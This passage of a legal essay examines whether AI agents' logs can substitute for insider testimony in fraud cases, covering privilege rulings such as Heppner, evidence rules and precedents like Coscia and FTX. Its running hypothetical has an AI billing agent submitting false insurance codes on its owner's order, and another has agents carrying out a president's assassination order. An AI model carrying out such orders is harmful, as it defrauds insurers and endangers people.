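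The EU's e-Evidence Regulation is meant to remove this delay between member states. It applies from August 18, 2026, and lets a court in one member state order a provider's office or legal representative in another to produce data, normally within ten days, or eight hours in an emergency. A court can generally order content only if the suspected crime carries a maximum sentence of at least three years, as serious fraud usually does. Authorities can also order a provider to preserve data for 60 days, with a possible extension of 30.

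OpenAI serves European users through an Irish company. Under the policy it adopted in January 2026, investigators from outside Ireland generally had to go through the Irish authorities. If the regulation covers the service, a German court can go directly to the company. A company that processes data for users is covered only if storage is a defining part of the service. An agent service that saves its work until the customer deletes it seems to meet that test, but an API that retains no data may not.

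A billing firm could also choose a provider with no office in the United States or the EU. American investigators would then need help from that provider's government, which might take months to respond or might refuse. If the provider deleted logs after 30 days, they would almost certainly be gone before a foreign court acted. Investigators could still search the firm's own computers, and they could question its clerks as easily as before.

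### When the principal is a government

All these routes depend on the state wanting the log. An official who breaks the law through AI agents may control the investigators or be able to keep the log secret from them.

Outsiders have obtained some local officials' AI chats through public-records laws, which let anyone request government documents without probable cause or even suspicion. In 2025, journalists used Washington State's law to get ChatGPT conversations from two cities, according to the Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition's *Are the government's conversations with AI accessible under public records laws* (2026). The records revealed alleged bid-rigging through AI prompts and showed that half of a letter from Bellingham's mayor was ChatGPT's text word for word. The Texas transportation department also released many of its employees' chats.

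These releases are among the best evidence that records can substitute for insider testimony, because the journalists needed no insider to show them the conversations. But the journalists knew which offices to ask, and the officials had kept the chats and agreed to release them. Other officials have refused, including those at the US housing department, which cited an exemption for internal deliberations to withhold prompts used in making policy. Colorado Springs gave similar reasons for withholding its mayor's chats. By September 2026, no court had published a ruling on whether officials' AI conversations are public records.

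O'Keefe and colleagues raise a graver possibility, in which a president orders an assassination and AI agents carry it out. If people did the work, the order might have to pass through advisers, lawyers, officers and a team of soldiers. Any of them could refuse, resign, tell Congress or testify years later. If agents did it, much of the evidence might exist only in logs on government computers, perhaps on a classified network where the AI provider has no copy.

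The president would have several ways to keep those logs from investigators. The executive order on classification forbids classifying information to hide a crime, but a president can change the order, and outsiders can't check classified files for abuse. Freedom of information law exempts properly classified records, and the public generally can't request a president's own records until at least five years after the president leaves office. The Justice Department answers to the president and has long held that it can't prosecute a sitting president. Congress can demand the logs, but a White House can fight them in court for years.

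A later government might be unable to use the logs even if they are intact. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court gave former presidents absolute immunity for acts within their core constitutional powers and at least presumptive immunity for other official acts. It also restricted the use of immune acts as evidence in prosecutions for other conduct. Justice Sotomayor warned in dissent that a president could order a Navy SEAL team to assassinate a rival and be immune. The majority called warnings of this kind "fear mongering". These limits would apply to a soldier's testimony about an official act as well as to a log of it, but the soldier could still tell Congress and the public about the act.

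The Watergate affair is the closest precedent for getting incriminating records from a president. John Dean, Richard Nixon's former lawyer, testified in June 1973 that Nixon had taken part in covering up a burglary at the Democratic Party's offices. Nixon denied it. The next month an aide, Alexander Butterfield, told Senate investigators that a hidden system, known to very few people, recorded the president's conversations. When the special prosecutor demanded the tapes, Nixon had him fired. One tape had a gap of eighteen and a half minutes. In July 1974, the Supreme Court unanimously ordered Nixon to hand over the recordings. In one of them he approved a plan to use the CIA to obstruct the FBI, and he resigned within days of its release.

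The Nixon White House tapes were better evidence than John Dean's memory, and they helped force Nixon's resignation, which Dean's testimony alone had not done. But investigators learned that the tapes existed only because Alexander Butterfield, a former White House aide, answered a question about them. A president who relied on AI agents would need fewer such aides, so there might be no one to tell investigators which records exist.

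## Whether conversations with an AI agent are privileged

Nixon's lawyers argued that the tapes were privileged because a president has a legal right to keep conversations with advisers confidential. The Supreme Court accepted that presidents have this privilege but held that the needs of a criminal trial outweighed it. The owner of the billing firm can't claim this privilege, so the owner's lawyers would probably rely on lawyer-client privilege or the work product doctrine to keep prosecutors from reading the agent's log.

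### What the two protections cover

Lawyer-client privilege protects communications between a client and a lawyer that were made for legal advice, and that both meant to be confidential and kept confidential. The other side normally can't get these communications, however much it needs them. The privilege does not cover the underlying facts. If the owner told a lawyer that Dr. Ames's visits lasted ten minutes, the conversation would be protected, but prosecutors could still get the visit notes.

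The work product doctrine protects material that someone prepares because they expect litigation, such as a lawyer's notes of a witness interview. It is weaker than attorney-client privilege in that an opponent in a civil case can sometimes get factual material by showing a substantial need for it and no reasonable way to get the same information elsewhere. But it is harder to lose, because work product generally stays protected unless it goes to an adversary or is likely to reach one, while clients usually give up the privilege by telling an outsider what they told their lawyer.

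For most of the 14 months, the billing firm had no lawsuit or investigation to prepare for, so the work product doctrine would not cover the agent's everyday entries. The owner would have to rely on the privilege to protect them.

### Heppner's 31 documents

Bradley Heppner was chairman of GWG Holdings, a financial company that went bankrupt in 2022. Prosecutors accused him of defrauding its investors of more than $150 million. In 2025, after he had received a grand jury subpoena and knew he was the target of the investigation, he used Claude to write reports on how he might defend himself. His lawyers had not asked him to do this. That November, FBI agents searched his home and seized about 31 documents that recorded his exchanges with Claude.

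His lawyers claimed both protections. They argued that he had given Claude information he learned from them, had created the documents to talk to them, and had later shared the contents with them. Prosecutors agreed not to read the documents until the court decided.

The judge ruled for the prosecutors on February 10, 2026, four days after they filed their motion. Judge Jed Rakoff (2026), in *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner*, explained his reasons a week later. He found that the documents lacked at least two of the three elements of the privilege, and perhaps all of them:

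- **A lawyer.** Claude is not a lawyer, which was enough to defeat the claim. Rakoff added that recognised privileges depend on a trusting human relationship, for example with a licensed professional who has duties to the client and can face discipline.
- **Confidentiality.** Anthropic's privacy policy stated that the company collected users' inputs and Claude's outputs, used them for training and could disclose them to others, including government regulators. If any of Heppner's inputs had been privileged, he lost the privilege by sharing them with Claude and Anthropic.
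- **Legal advice.** Rakoff thought this might be a closer question, because Heppner said he was preparing to talk to his lawyers. But since they had not told him to use Claude, what mattered was whether he wanted legal advice from Claude itself. When prosecutors asked Claude whether it could give such advice, it replied that it was not a lawyer and recommended finding one.

Sending the documents to his lawyers afterwards did not make them privileged.

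Rakoff also rejected the work product claim because, in his view, the doctrine exists to protect lawyers' thinking and Heppner had acted on his own. His lawyer conceded that the documents did not reflect the defence strategy when Heppner wrote them, though they later affected it. When the two sides exchange evidence before trial, a federal rule lets defendants withhold papers they made for their own defence. The rule did not help Heppner because the FBI had seized his papers in a search.

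Rakoff did not decide whether the conversations would have been privileged if a lawyer had told Heppner to use Claude, but he wrote that Claude "might arguably" then have functioned like a professional working as the lawyer's agent. The idea comes from *United States v. Kovel* (1961), which concerned an accountant employed by a tax law firm. The appeals court compared him to an interpreter who helps a lawyer understand a client.

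In May 2026 a jury convicted Heppner of securities fraud, wire fraud, conspiracy and making false statements to auditors. *GWG's Heppner hires Puff Daddy's attorneys as criminal sentencing looms* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the court postponed his October sentencing without setting a new date and that he reportedly plans to appeal. Defendants normally cannot appeal until they are sentenced, so a higher court may not consider the Claude documents for some time.

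Prosecutors still needed witnesses even though they had the right to read the documents. According to Law360's *USA v. Heppner*, Rakoff suggested that using the documents at trial could be problematic. One likely difficulty is that they contained information from Heppner's lawyers, who might have had to testify about it. Prosecutors also called one of Heppner's business associates as a witness, according to the Little Apple Post (2026). Heppner wrote the documents to prepare his defence, years after GWG collapsed, whereas the billing agent's log dates from the time of the fraud.

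### Four civil cases that protected AI chats

On the day Rakoff announced his decision, Anthony Patti, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan, ruled the other way in a civil case, *Warner v. Gilbarco* (2026). Sohyon Warner, who had no lawyer, was suing Gilbarco over her employment, and the company demanded everything about her use of AI in the lawsuit. Patti refused to make her hand it over, first because the company had filed its motion 18 days after the deadline for gathering evidence. He also held that, even if the motion had been on time, the material was protected as Warner's work product. He reasoned that she had not waived the protection by using ChatGPT, because AI programs are "tools, not persons" and she had not disclosed anything to an adversary.

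In March, Magistrate Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell (2026) gave a fuller explanation in *Archie Morgan v. V2X, Inc*. Morgan was suing his former employer for discrimination, also without a lawyer. The federal rule for civil cases protects material prepared "by or for" a party, and its drafters amended it in 1970 to cover more than lawyers' work. The judge distinguished *Heppner* because it was a criminal case and because Heppner had acted separately from his lawyers, while Morgan was representing himself.

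She also doubted that a provider's access to data ends all confidentiality, and asked whether everyone with a Gmail account had given up theirs. But she ordered Morgan to name any AI tool he had used with the company's confidential information, because he had not shown that the name would reveal his strategy.

A Texas case in June came closer to Heppner's situation. Kris Tate had used ChatGPT to work through a business dispute, and his company had lawyers. Schwegmann and Barnes (2026) report in *What the Feds Took, Texas May Protect* that Judge Grant Dorfman read the chats privately and let the company withhold most of them. The Texas rule also protects material prepared "by or for" a party, and Dorfman applied it to Tate's own work. He still ordered the company to name the tool, identify all the evidence from the lawsuit that Tate had given ChatGPT, and hand over some pages that were not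 work product. The ruling is not final, so other judges may give it little weight.

The next day, a New York state court considered a subpoena to OpenAI. John Recchio was defending himself in a lawsuit involving a lending company. His opponents wanted the prompts and answers behind his court filings, and any others that mentioned them, the company or the case. In *Assini v Hayward*, Justice Rhonda Fischer (2026) found the reasoning in *Morgan* persuasive and cancelled the subpoena. OpenAI does not have to produce anything unless a court later orders it to.

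| Case and judge | Type of case | Did the AI user have a lawyer? | Lawyer-client privilege | Work product protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Heppner*, Rakoff | Federal criminal | Yes | No | No |
| *Warner*, Patti | Federal civil | No | Not decided | Yes |
| *Morgan*, Dominguez Braswell | Federal civil | No | Not decided | Yes, but not for the tool's name |
| *Tate*, Dorfman | Texas civil | Yes | Not decided | Yes, for most of the chats |
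| *Assini*, Fischer | New York civil | No | Not decided | Yes |

None of the four civil rulings held that a conversation with an AI is privileged the way a conversation with a lawyer is. Perkins Coie's *Heppner and Gilbarco* argues that *Heppner* and *Warner* are consistent because the judges applied established rules to different facts. Some accounts exaggerate the conflict. Foley & Lardner, for example, cites *Heppner* as holding that sharing work product with an AI waives the protection, but Rakoff did not reach that question because he found that Heppner's documents were not work product.

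There is still disagreement about work product. Both Heppner and Tate had lawyers, and both used AI to prepare for a legal fight. Rakoff openly disagreed with a 2021 civil ruling from his own court that protected a plaintiff's communications without requiring that a lawyer direct them. McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI’s Evidentiary Issues* (2026) calls his rejection of the work product claim surprising. If other courts read the doctrine more broadly in criminal cases, a suspect's defence notes could be protected even when police seize them with a warrant.

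That would make little difference to the billing log, because the civil rulings protect preparation for litigation and "Level 5 from now on" was an instruction about ordinary work.

Courts also relied on other rules in two newer rulings. Spencer Fane explains that the order to disclose the expert's prompts in the Shell lawsuit treated them as part of her method, not as protected notes or drafts. The district judge upheld that order in November. The December ruling in *Airbnb v. Tillman* enforced a confidentiality order. Tillman had used ChatGPT to help write nearly every document he filed, and Robinson reports that the court refused to strike those filings or ban AI from the whole case.

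### Should AI conversations have their own privilege?

In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for an "AI privilege". Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege’s Fragility in AI Era* (2026) quotes him as saying that talking to an AI "should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor". The month before, a court had ordered OpenAI to preserve users' deleted chats, so the company had its own reasons to want this privilege. But users would benefit too, since many ask chatbots about their health or legal problems.

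One argument for more protection is that professional help is expensive. *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner* (Curl and Kshirsagar, 2026) gives the example of a defendant who needs a translator to talk to a lawyer. Using a human interpreter does not endanger the privilege, but it costs $50 to $150 an hour. Under Rakoff's reasoning, a defendant who uses an AI translator instead could lose the privilege. A forensic accountant, who might organise a client's financial records for a lawyer, costs even more, at $300 to $500 an hour.

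Curl and Kshirsagar nevertheless agree that Heppner should have lost. Printouts of Google searches about securities fraud would not have been privileged either, nor would a conversation with a knowledgeable friend. They object to Rakoff's reliance on a privacy policy, because many email and cloud storage providers have similar terms and lawyers use those services without losing the privilege. They also find his reasoning inconsistent, because he treated Claude as software when asking whether it could have a professional relationship with Heppner, but as an outsider hearing a secret when asking about confidentiality.

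Their solution is narrower than Altman's. Courts would ask whether the client prepared the material for a lawyer, whether it reveals privileged communications and whether the client took reasonable steps to keep it confidential. This would protect the person using the translator without making every chatbot conversation privileged.

As Bloomberg Government points out, prosecutors quoted Anthropic's consumer policy without proving that it governed Heppner's account. Some business contracts provide much more confidentiality. If the billing firm had such a contract, its conversations with the agent might satisfy the second element of the privilege, but the agent still would not be a lawyer.

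Congress or a state legislature could create an AI privilege. Federal courts can also recognise new privileges, as the Supreme Court did for psychotherapy in *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996). A police officer had killed a man and then attended about 50 counselling sessions, and the man's family wanted the counsellor's notes. The Court reasoned that a privilege would deprive courts of little evidence, because without confidentiality patients would not speak openly enough to make many of the useful statements.

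That reasoning is harder to apply to AI. Hundreds of millions of people already confide in chatbots without a privilege, so creating one would deprive courts of evidence that now exists. Supporters of a privilege can reply that many users don't realise their chats could end up in court and may become more careful once they do. Dominguez Braswell cites research suggesting that people share sensitive information with chatbots without understanding what happens to it.

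The most basic objection to a privilege, for which Rakoff quotes Ira Robbins's *Against an AI Privilege*, is that an AI has no professional duties to the user. A lawyer who reveals a client's secrets can lose the right to practise. Scope is also a problem, because lawyers mostly give advice, while agents also do the work. A privilege for all conversations with AI would cover the owner's order about Dr. Ames and the agent's daily warnings, even though a court could make a clerk repeat the same order. Under such a privilege, a company could replace staff who might testify with agents whose records no one else could use.

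A narrower law could protect only requests for legal or medical advice, but someone would have to find those requests. In the *New York Times* case, reviewing the newspaper's own AI logs was estimated to take about a minute per entry. At that pace, one person would need more than two working years to check the billing agent's log. Software could narrow the search, but the two sides would probably argue about what it missed.

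### The crime-fraud exception

Even conversations with a real lawyer lose the privilege if the client uses the lawyer to commit or conceal a crime or fraud. This crime-fraud exception covers continuing and future wrongdoing, but a client who seeks legal defense for a past crime normally keeps the privilege.

The lawyer does not have to know about the crime. In 2017, a federal judge ordered a lawyer for Paul Manafort, Donald Trump's former campaign chairman, to answer a grand jury's questions about letters she had sent to the Justice Department. The judge found that Manafort and an associate had probably used her to give the government false information about their work for Ukrainian clients, and did not require proof that she knew it was false.

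The U.S. Department of Justice says Heppner falsified the minutes of a board meeting after GWG received an SEC subpoena, and had them sent to the SEC. If he had asked an unsuspecting lawyer to send them, prosecutors could have used the crime-fraud exception to ask what he told that lawyer.

Prosecutors can't read privileged conversations to check whether the crime-fraud exception applies. Under *United States v. Zolin* (1989), they must first give the judge facts that would lead a reasonable person to believe, in good faith, that the conversations may reveal evidence that the exception applies. The judge can then review the conversations privately.

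#### Asking whether a practice is legal

Suppose the owner asked, before the scheme began, "Can we bill a ten-minute visit as forty minutes?" If the owner asked a lawyer and honestly wanted to know, the question and answer would be privileged. They would generally stay privileged even if the owner ignored the advice, because the owner did not use it to commit the fraud. If the owner instead asked how to hide the false codes from the insurer, the crime-fraud exception would apply.

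If the owner asked the agent, prosecutors would not need the exception, because on Rakoff's reasoning the conversation would not be privileged. If the agent answered that this would be fraud, the log would show that the owner was warned, as Krafton's chief executive was about the earnout. On this point the log would be more useful to prosecutors than the lawyer, who normally could not reveal a conversation with the owner.

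The lack of privilege would also hurt honest owners. If an owner discovered old billing mistakes and asked the agent how serious they were, the insurer might later use that conversation in a lawsuit, whereas the same question to a lawyer would be privileged.

#### Ordering the false claims

The order to use level 5 for all of Dr. Ames's visits was not a request for legal advice, so it would not be privileged even if the owner had sent it to a lawyer. The crime-fraud exception would remove any remaining protection. An AI privilege modelled on attorney-client privilege would presumably include the same exception.

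But an AI privilege could slow investigators down, because they might have to convince a judge that the exception applied before they could read the order. Evidence that would support a search warrant might be enough, but they would have to make sure the provider did not delete the log in the meantime.

#### Routing all the work through company counsel

Rakoff did not rule out that an AI could act as a lawyer's agent, so the owner might put a company lawyer in charge of the billing agent and mark every message "at the direction of counsel". Bloomberg Government advises companies to set up their legal chatbots as agents of counsel, with a lawyer controlling the tool and receiving summaries of employees' questions, but warns that nobody has tested how far this protection goes.

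The advice concerns chatbots that answer legal questions, but submitting medical claims is ordinary business. The *Kovel* court said that no privilege exists if the client wants an accountant's services rather than a lawyer's advice. Courts look at the purpose of a message and don't have to accept its label. In the advertising case against Google, Judge Brinkema criticised the company for misusing the privilege as well as deleting chats.

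Bloomberg Government also suggests deleting chats after 21 days unless there is a duty to preserve them. If the billing firm did this, most of its log would be unavailable even if no privilege applied.

A genuine legal review would have more protection. If the insurer threatened to sue and the firm's lawyer asked the agent to compare Dr. Ames's notes with the billing codes, the agent's report would probably be work product. In *Warner*, Patti protected two reports from the company's internal investigations on similar grounds. But he noted that Warner had the names of everyone the company had interviewed and could have questioned them herself.

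If the firm's lawyer had gathered the facts from an agent instead of three clerks, the insurer would have nobody to question. It could still demand the agent's original log, which does not become privileged just because a lawyer reads it. If the original no longer existed, the insurer could argue that it had a substantial need for the facts in the lawyer's report, though it might not get the lawyer's opinions about them.

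This arrangement also adds a human who may discover the fraud. Lawyers may not knowingly help clients commit crimes, and many states allow them to report a client who used their services for a fraud that causes serious financial harm. The privilege belongs to the company rather than to the owner personally, so if the billing firm went bankrupt, a court-appointed trustee could waive it and give the insurer the lawyer's files.

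European competition law gives companies less room to use this method. The EU's highest court held in *Akzo Nobel* (2010) that a company's communications with its in-house lawyers are not privileged in the European Commission's competition investigations. Communications with an outside lawyer could be protected, but only if they are connected with the company's rights of defence.

### Accomplices who refuse to answer

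A conversation with a clerk about how to cheat the insurer would not normally be privileged either. Marriage is the main complication, because a clerk who was the owner's spouse could refuse to testify against the owner in a federal criminal trial. A separate privilege covers confidential talk between spouses, but many federal courts make an exception if the couple were planning a crime together.

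Even if a conversation is not privileged, a clerk who took part in the fraud can refuse to describe the conversation until prosecutors obtain a court order granting immunity. Prosecutors then can't use the testimony, or any evidence derived from it, against the clerk. If they later prosecute the clerk, *Kastigar v. United States* (1972) requires them to prove that all their evidence came from independent sources.

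Some witnesses refuse to testify even when they have immunity. In 1996 Susan McDougal, a former partner of Bill and Hillary Clinton in the Whitewater property venture, refused to answer a grand jury's questions about the Clintons. She spent 18 months in jail for contempt of court.

The billing agent has no right against self-incrimination, so prosecutors can read the order about Dr. Ames without giving anyone immunity.

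## Proving a case in court from logs without a witness

Once prosecutors have read the order about Dr. Ames, they have to get it admitted as evidence and persuade a jury that it proves a crime. American evidence rules make admission fairly easy. Persuading the jury is harder, because fraud depends on what the owner knew and intended.

### Getting the log into evidence

A party that offers a record must authenticate it, which means showing that it is what the party says it is. Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires only enough evidence for a reasonable juror to find the record genuine. Since December 2017, Rule 902(13) has let a qualified person certify in writing that a record came from a system that produces accurate results. Rule 902(14) allows a similar certificate for copied data, usually based on a match between the digital fingerprints of the copy and the original. An engineer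 at the provider could therefore authenticate the billing agent's log without coming to court.

The certificate would not prove who typed the order. In *United States v. Vayner* (2014), prosecutors offered a printout of a Russian social media page with the defendant's name, photograph and work history. A federal appeals court threw out his conviction because prosecutors had not shown that he created the page. The billing firm's owner could likewise say that an office manager had used the account, and prosecutors would need login records or the owner's phone to rebut that claim.

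The owner could also call the log a forgery. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which proposes changes to the federal rules, has drafted a Rule 901(c) for claims that generative AI fabricated an item of evidence. The party making the claim would first need evidence of fabrication, and the other side would then have to show that the item was more likely than not authentic. The committee is holding the draft in reserve because courts have seen few examples. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake Evidence* (2026), only 15 of 931 judges surveyed had dealt with a deepfake challenge. A log is plain text, so it can be forged without AI, and sending fingerprints of it to the insurer each day would be a better safeguard than this rule.

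The next objection is hearsay. Courts generally exclude an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it asserts is true, but this rule does not exclude most of the billing log.

| Entry in the log | Why a court would probably admit it |
|---|---|
| Owner's message: "Level 5 from now on" | Rule 801(d)(2) allows prosecutors to use a defendant's own statements against the defendant |
| Daily report: "Notes support a lower code for 16" | It shows that the owner received a warning, whether or not the warning was correct |
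| Visit note: "Seen 10 min" | A person wrote it, so it is hearsay, but there is an exception for records that a business keeps routinely |
| Claim 4471, code 99215 | Prosecutors offer it as a false statement, not a true one |
| Reasoning text: "Note supports 99212" | The rule covers statements by a person, and the agent is not a person |

The owner can't use Rule 801(d)(2) to introduce their own innocent-sounding messages. But if prosecutors quote part of a message in a misleading way, Rule 106 lets the owner have the rest admitted.

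Courts have already accepted the argument in the last row for simpler machines. *Machine Testimony* (Roth, 2017) describes the case of Paciano Lizarraga-Tirado, who was charged with illegally re-entering the United States but said he was arrested in Mexico. An officer had entered her GPS coordinates into Google Earth, which placed a marker north of the border. The appeals court said the marker would have been "classic hearsay" if someone had placed it by hand, but held that the output of a mechanical process is not hearsay. The Advisory Committee thinks the hearsay rule probably does not apply to AI output either, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

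In criminal trials, the Sixth Amendment's Confrontation Clause gives defendants the right to face the witnesses against them. Since *Crawford v. Washington* (2004), prosecutors generally can't use a "testimonial" statement, roughly one made for use in a prosecution, unless the defendant can cross-examine the person who made it. The billing log should pass this test because the firm created it to run its business. But if a human analyst sorts the false claims from the true ones for trial, that analyst will probably have to testify, because the Supreme Court held in *Smith v. Arizona* (2024) that an expert could not pass on an absent analyst's testimonial findings to the jury.

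If an AI model does the sorting, there may be no person to call as a witness. Roth argues that a machine can be a "witness" under the Sixth Amendment, and that defendants should have a real opportunity to challenge its credibility even though it can't take the stand. In response to judges who consider this impossible or impractical, Welton (2024) works out which rights would be useful against which kinds of machine.

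### Proposed Rule 707

A genuine log can still contain mistakes. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses the criticism that one part of Rule 901 wrongly treats a system's accuracy as a matter of authentication. Rule 702 separately requires human experts to rely on sufficient facts and reliable methods. It is unclear whether that requirement applies when a party offers an AI system's conclusion without an expert.

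Proposed Rule 707 would apply Rule 702's standard for expert testimony to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert. In May 2025 the committee voted 8–1 to publish the proposal for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Some critics worried that the rule would encourage parties to offer AI evidence without experts. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* quotes Roth's reply that "the status quo already allows this."

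The committee rewrote the proposal in May 2026 but did not send it forward. The new draft would normally require an expert to explain how the AI system produced its output reliably. Under the accompanying note, judges would also consider what records the system keeps, what it deletes and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version would take effect for more than three years. According to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, the committee scheduled a symposium for October on whether the rules are needed. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are now "inching toward mothballing" the project.

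The rule would matter less in the billing case than its history suggests. It covers only output that would count as expert opinion if a person gave it, so it would not affect the owner's messages or the list of claims. It might cover the agent's statement that 16 notes supported a lower code, if prosecutors used that statement to prove the codes were false. They could avoid the problem by paying a billing expert to read the 16 notes.

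### How machine records mislead

The hearsay rule exists because people lie, speak ambiguously, forget and misperceive. Roth identifies matching "black box dangers" in machines. A machine's output can be false because someone designed the machine to produce falsehoods or because it learned to. The output can also be imprecise or ambiguous, and the machine can analyse an event wrongly because of bad code, bad input or worn parts. Competing programs have also produced different results from the same scientific evidence.

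The billing log could have any of these faults. A vendor might have programmed the agent to describe every claim as "verified". The word "adj." might mean an adjustment or an invented visit. The agent might have opened the wrong patient's note. Roth would give the other side access to the machine before trial, including the chance to test it with different inputs, and would require disclosure of its earlier statements. She does not propose excluding risky machine evidence, because people's failings are one reason courts turned to machines.

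Between 1999 and 2015, in what became known as the Post Office scandal, British courts convicted more than 900 people who ran post offices, after an accounting system called Horizon showed money missing from their branches. English law presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone gave the court a reason to doubt it. The defendants had no good way to find a reason without access to the system, which the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, controlled. In 2019, a High Court judge found that software errors could have caused the shortfalls.

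Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu engineer, testified in that case that staff could change branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office had long denied. The records had looked consistent, and an insider had to explain why people should not trust them. AI agents replace a firm's clerks, not the provider's engineers, so a witness like Roll might still exist. But that witness would know about the system, not the owner's orders.

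### Questioning a clerk and rerunning an agent

An expert can test whether an AI agent would have used the higher code if the owner hadn't told it to. The expert gives the same model the text it received just before it billed patient 2207, changes one fact and records which code it picks. A clerk who is asked the same question can only guess, and may guess in a way that reduces the clerk's own blame. The numbers below are invented.

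| Change to the log | Runs out of 100 with the forty-minute code |
|---|---|
| None | 98 |
| Saved rule "Ames: bill 99215" removed | 2 |
| Saved rule removed, and visit length changed from 10 minutes to 45 | 96 |
| Owner's message changed to "Ames is still coming out too low. Check the codes," and all later steps rerun | 3 |

The first row shows that the test reproduces the agent's original behaviour. The second suggests that the saved rule caused the false code. The third shows that the agent can read a visit note correctly, and the fourth makes it harder for the owner to argue that the agent would have cheated anyway. No one could run these tests on a human clerk. Results like these would be strong evidence of what caused the false claims, but they would not show whether the owner knew that Ames's visits were short.

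#### Random variation

A model usually chooses each word partly at random, so the same input can produce different answers. Turning the randomness off does not always make the answers match, because small differences in how a busy server does its arithmetic can change a word and everything after it. In 2025, researchers at Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt to an open-weight model 1,000 times with the randomness off and got 80 different answers. They then changed the software so that all 1,000 answers matched, but a provider may not have used such software when the fraud took place.

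The expert can therefore estimate how often the agent would pick a code, but can't replay what happened on March 11. Small tests also miss rare behaviour. If the agent picked the false code in 3% of cases without the owner's rule, there would be about a 5% chance (0.97¹⁰⁰) of seeing no false codes in 100 runs. At 200 claims a day, that rate would produce an average of six false claims a day that nobody ordered.

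Each side could also try dozens of changes and show the jury only the helpful ones. A judge could reduce this problem by requiring both experts to disclose every run.

#### Retired versions and missing inputs

Fraud cases often reach trial years after the events, and by then the provider may have withdrawn the model. Its successor might refuse to use the false code, but that would prove nothing about the original. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, but keeping the weights does not give a defendant's expert access to them. The expert would also need the provider's hidden instructions and the exact replies from other programs.

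An open-weight model is easier to rerun because anyone can keep a copy. If investigators found the log on the owner's computer, they could test the same model without anyone's cooperation.

#### Asking the agent why

An investigator could ask the agent why it chose the code, but the agent would have to answer from the log because it has no other memory of the decision. Its answer would be closer to the opinion of a colleague who has read the file than to the testimony of the person who did the work. A leading question could also produce the answer the investigator wants, and the agent could not be charged with perjury for a false answer.

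People, like AI agents, invent explanations for their own behaviour. But a clerk may also remember conversations that nobody wrote down, and rerunning an agent cannot recover those.

### Michael Coscia's trading programs

In 2011 the commodities trader Michael Coscia used two programs that he had hired Jeremiah Park to design. Prosecutors charged him with commodities fraud and with spoofing, which means placing an order intending to cancel it before anyone can trade on it. A jury convicted him, and the judge sentenced him to three years in prison.

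The Seventh Circuit's *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017) describes one round of trading in copper. Coscia offered to sell five contracts slightly above the market price, then placed large orders to buy, which made demand look strong and pushed the price up. After selling the five, he placed an order to buy five contracts at a lower price and offered 184 for sale to push the price down. He bought his five and cancelled the large orders. The round took about two thirds of a second. Over roughly ten weeks, his trading programs repeated the pattern tens of thousands of times and made him $1.4 million.

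Trading records proved what Coscia had done. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, other traders filled 35.61% of his small orders but only 0.08% of his large ones. Just 0.57% of his large orders stayed open for more than a second, compared with 65% of those from other high-speed traders. But traders routinely and lawfully cancel orders, so the remaining question was whether he had intended to cancel the large orders when he placed them.

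The design of the programs helped answer it. They cancelled the large orders after a set time, usually milliseconds, or when someone filled part of a large order or all of a small one. An expert could probably have worked out these rules from the code without Park. But Coscia offered an innocent explanation for them, testifying that cancelling large orders reduced his risk, and his lawyer argued that the orders were real because anyone could have traded on them.

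Park told the jury that Coscia had wanted the programs to act "like a decoy" and had talked about using them to "pump" the market. At the appeal hearing, Judge Kenneth Ripple pointed to Park's testimony as critical to proving intent, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Spoofing Decision Buoys Gov't Crackdown* (2017). His written opinion was more cautious, holding that no single piece of evidence necessarily established spoofing but that a jury could find intent from all of it together. The gap between 35.61% and 0.08% alone might have been enough for some juries, but the court did not have to decide whether it was sufficient.

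If Coscia had asked an AI agent to write the programs, the log could have contained a dated message from him using the word "decoy". But the agent could have written them from the cancellation rules without knowing the reason for those rules. If he had typed only the rules, the log would have added little evidence beyond the code itself.

A human programmer may not know why a client wants a piece of software either. In 2019 prosecutors tried Jitesh Thakkar, whose company had built software for another spoofer, Navinder Sarao. Sarao had pleaded guilty and testified for the government, but he said he had not told Thakkar that he meant to manipulate the market. The judge acquitted Thakkar of conspiracy, the jury could not agree on the other charges, and prosecutors dropped the case.

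### FTX's code and its executives

Sam Bankman-Fried ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and controlled Alameda Research, a trading firm that used it. Alameda spent billions of dollars of FTX customers' money. When customers rushed to withdraw their money in November 2022, about $8 billion was missing.

FTX's code and databases showed that Alameda had privileges other customers lacked. Its account could fall below zero, it could borrow up to $65 billion, and the software would not automatically sell its assets when its bets lost money. FTX added the first of these privileges on July 31, 2019, the same day Bankman-Fried wrote on Twitter that Alameda's account was "just like everyone else's". The code also showed that the published size of FTX's insurance fund was false, because the program increased the figure each day using a random number.

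These records proved that FTX had misled its customers, but not who had ordered the changes or what Bankman-Fried understood about them. He argued that he had acted in good faith and relied on colleagues who handled the details. Bitcoin Magazine recounts that three former deputies pleaded guilty and testified against him: Alameda's chief executive Caroline Ellison, FTX's co-founder Gary Wang and its head of engineering Nishad Singh. "Sam directed me to commit these crimes," Ellison told the jury. She also said she had prepared seven versions of Alameda's balance sheet for a worried lender and that Bankman-Fried had chosen which one to send. The files could show that seven versions existed, but the jury needed her testimony to learn who had chosen the seventh and why.

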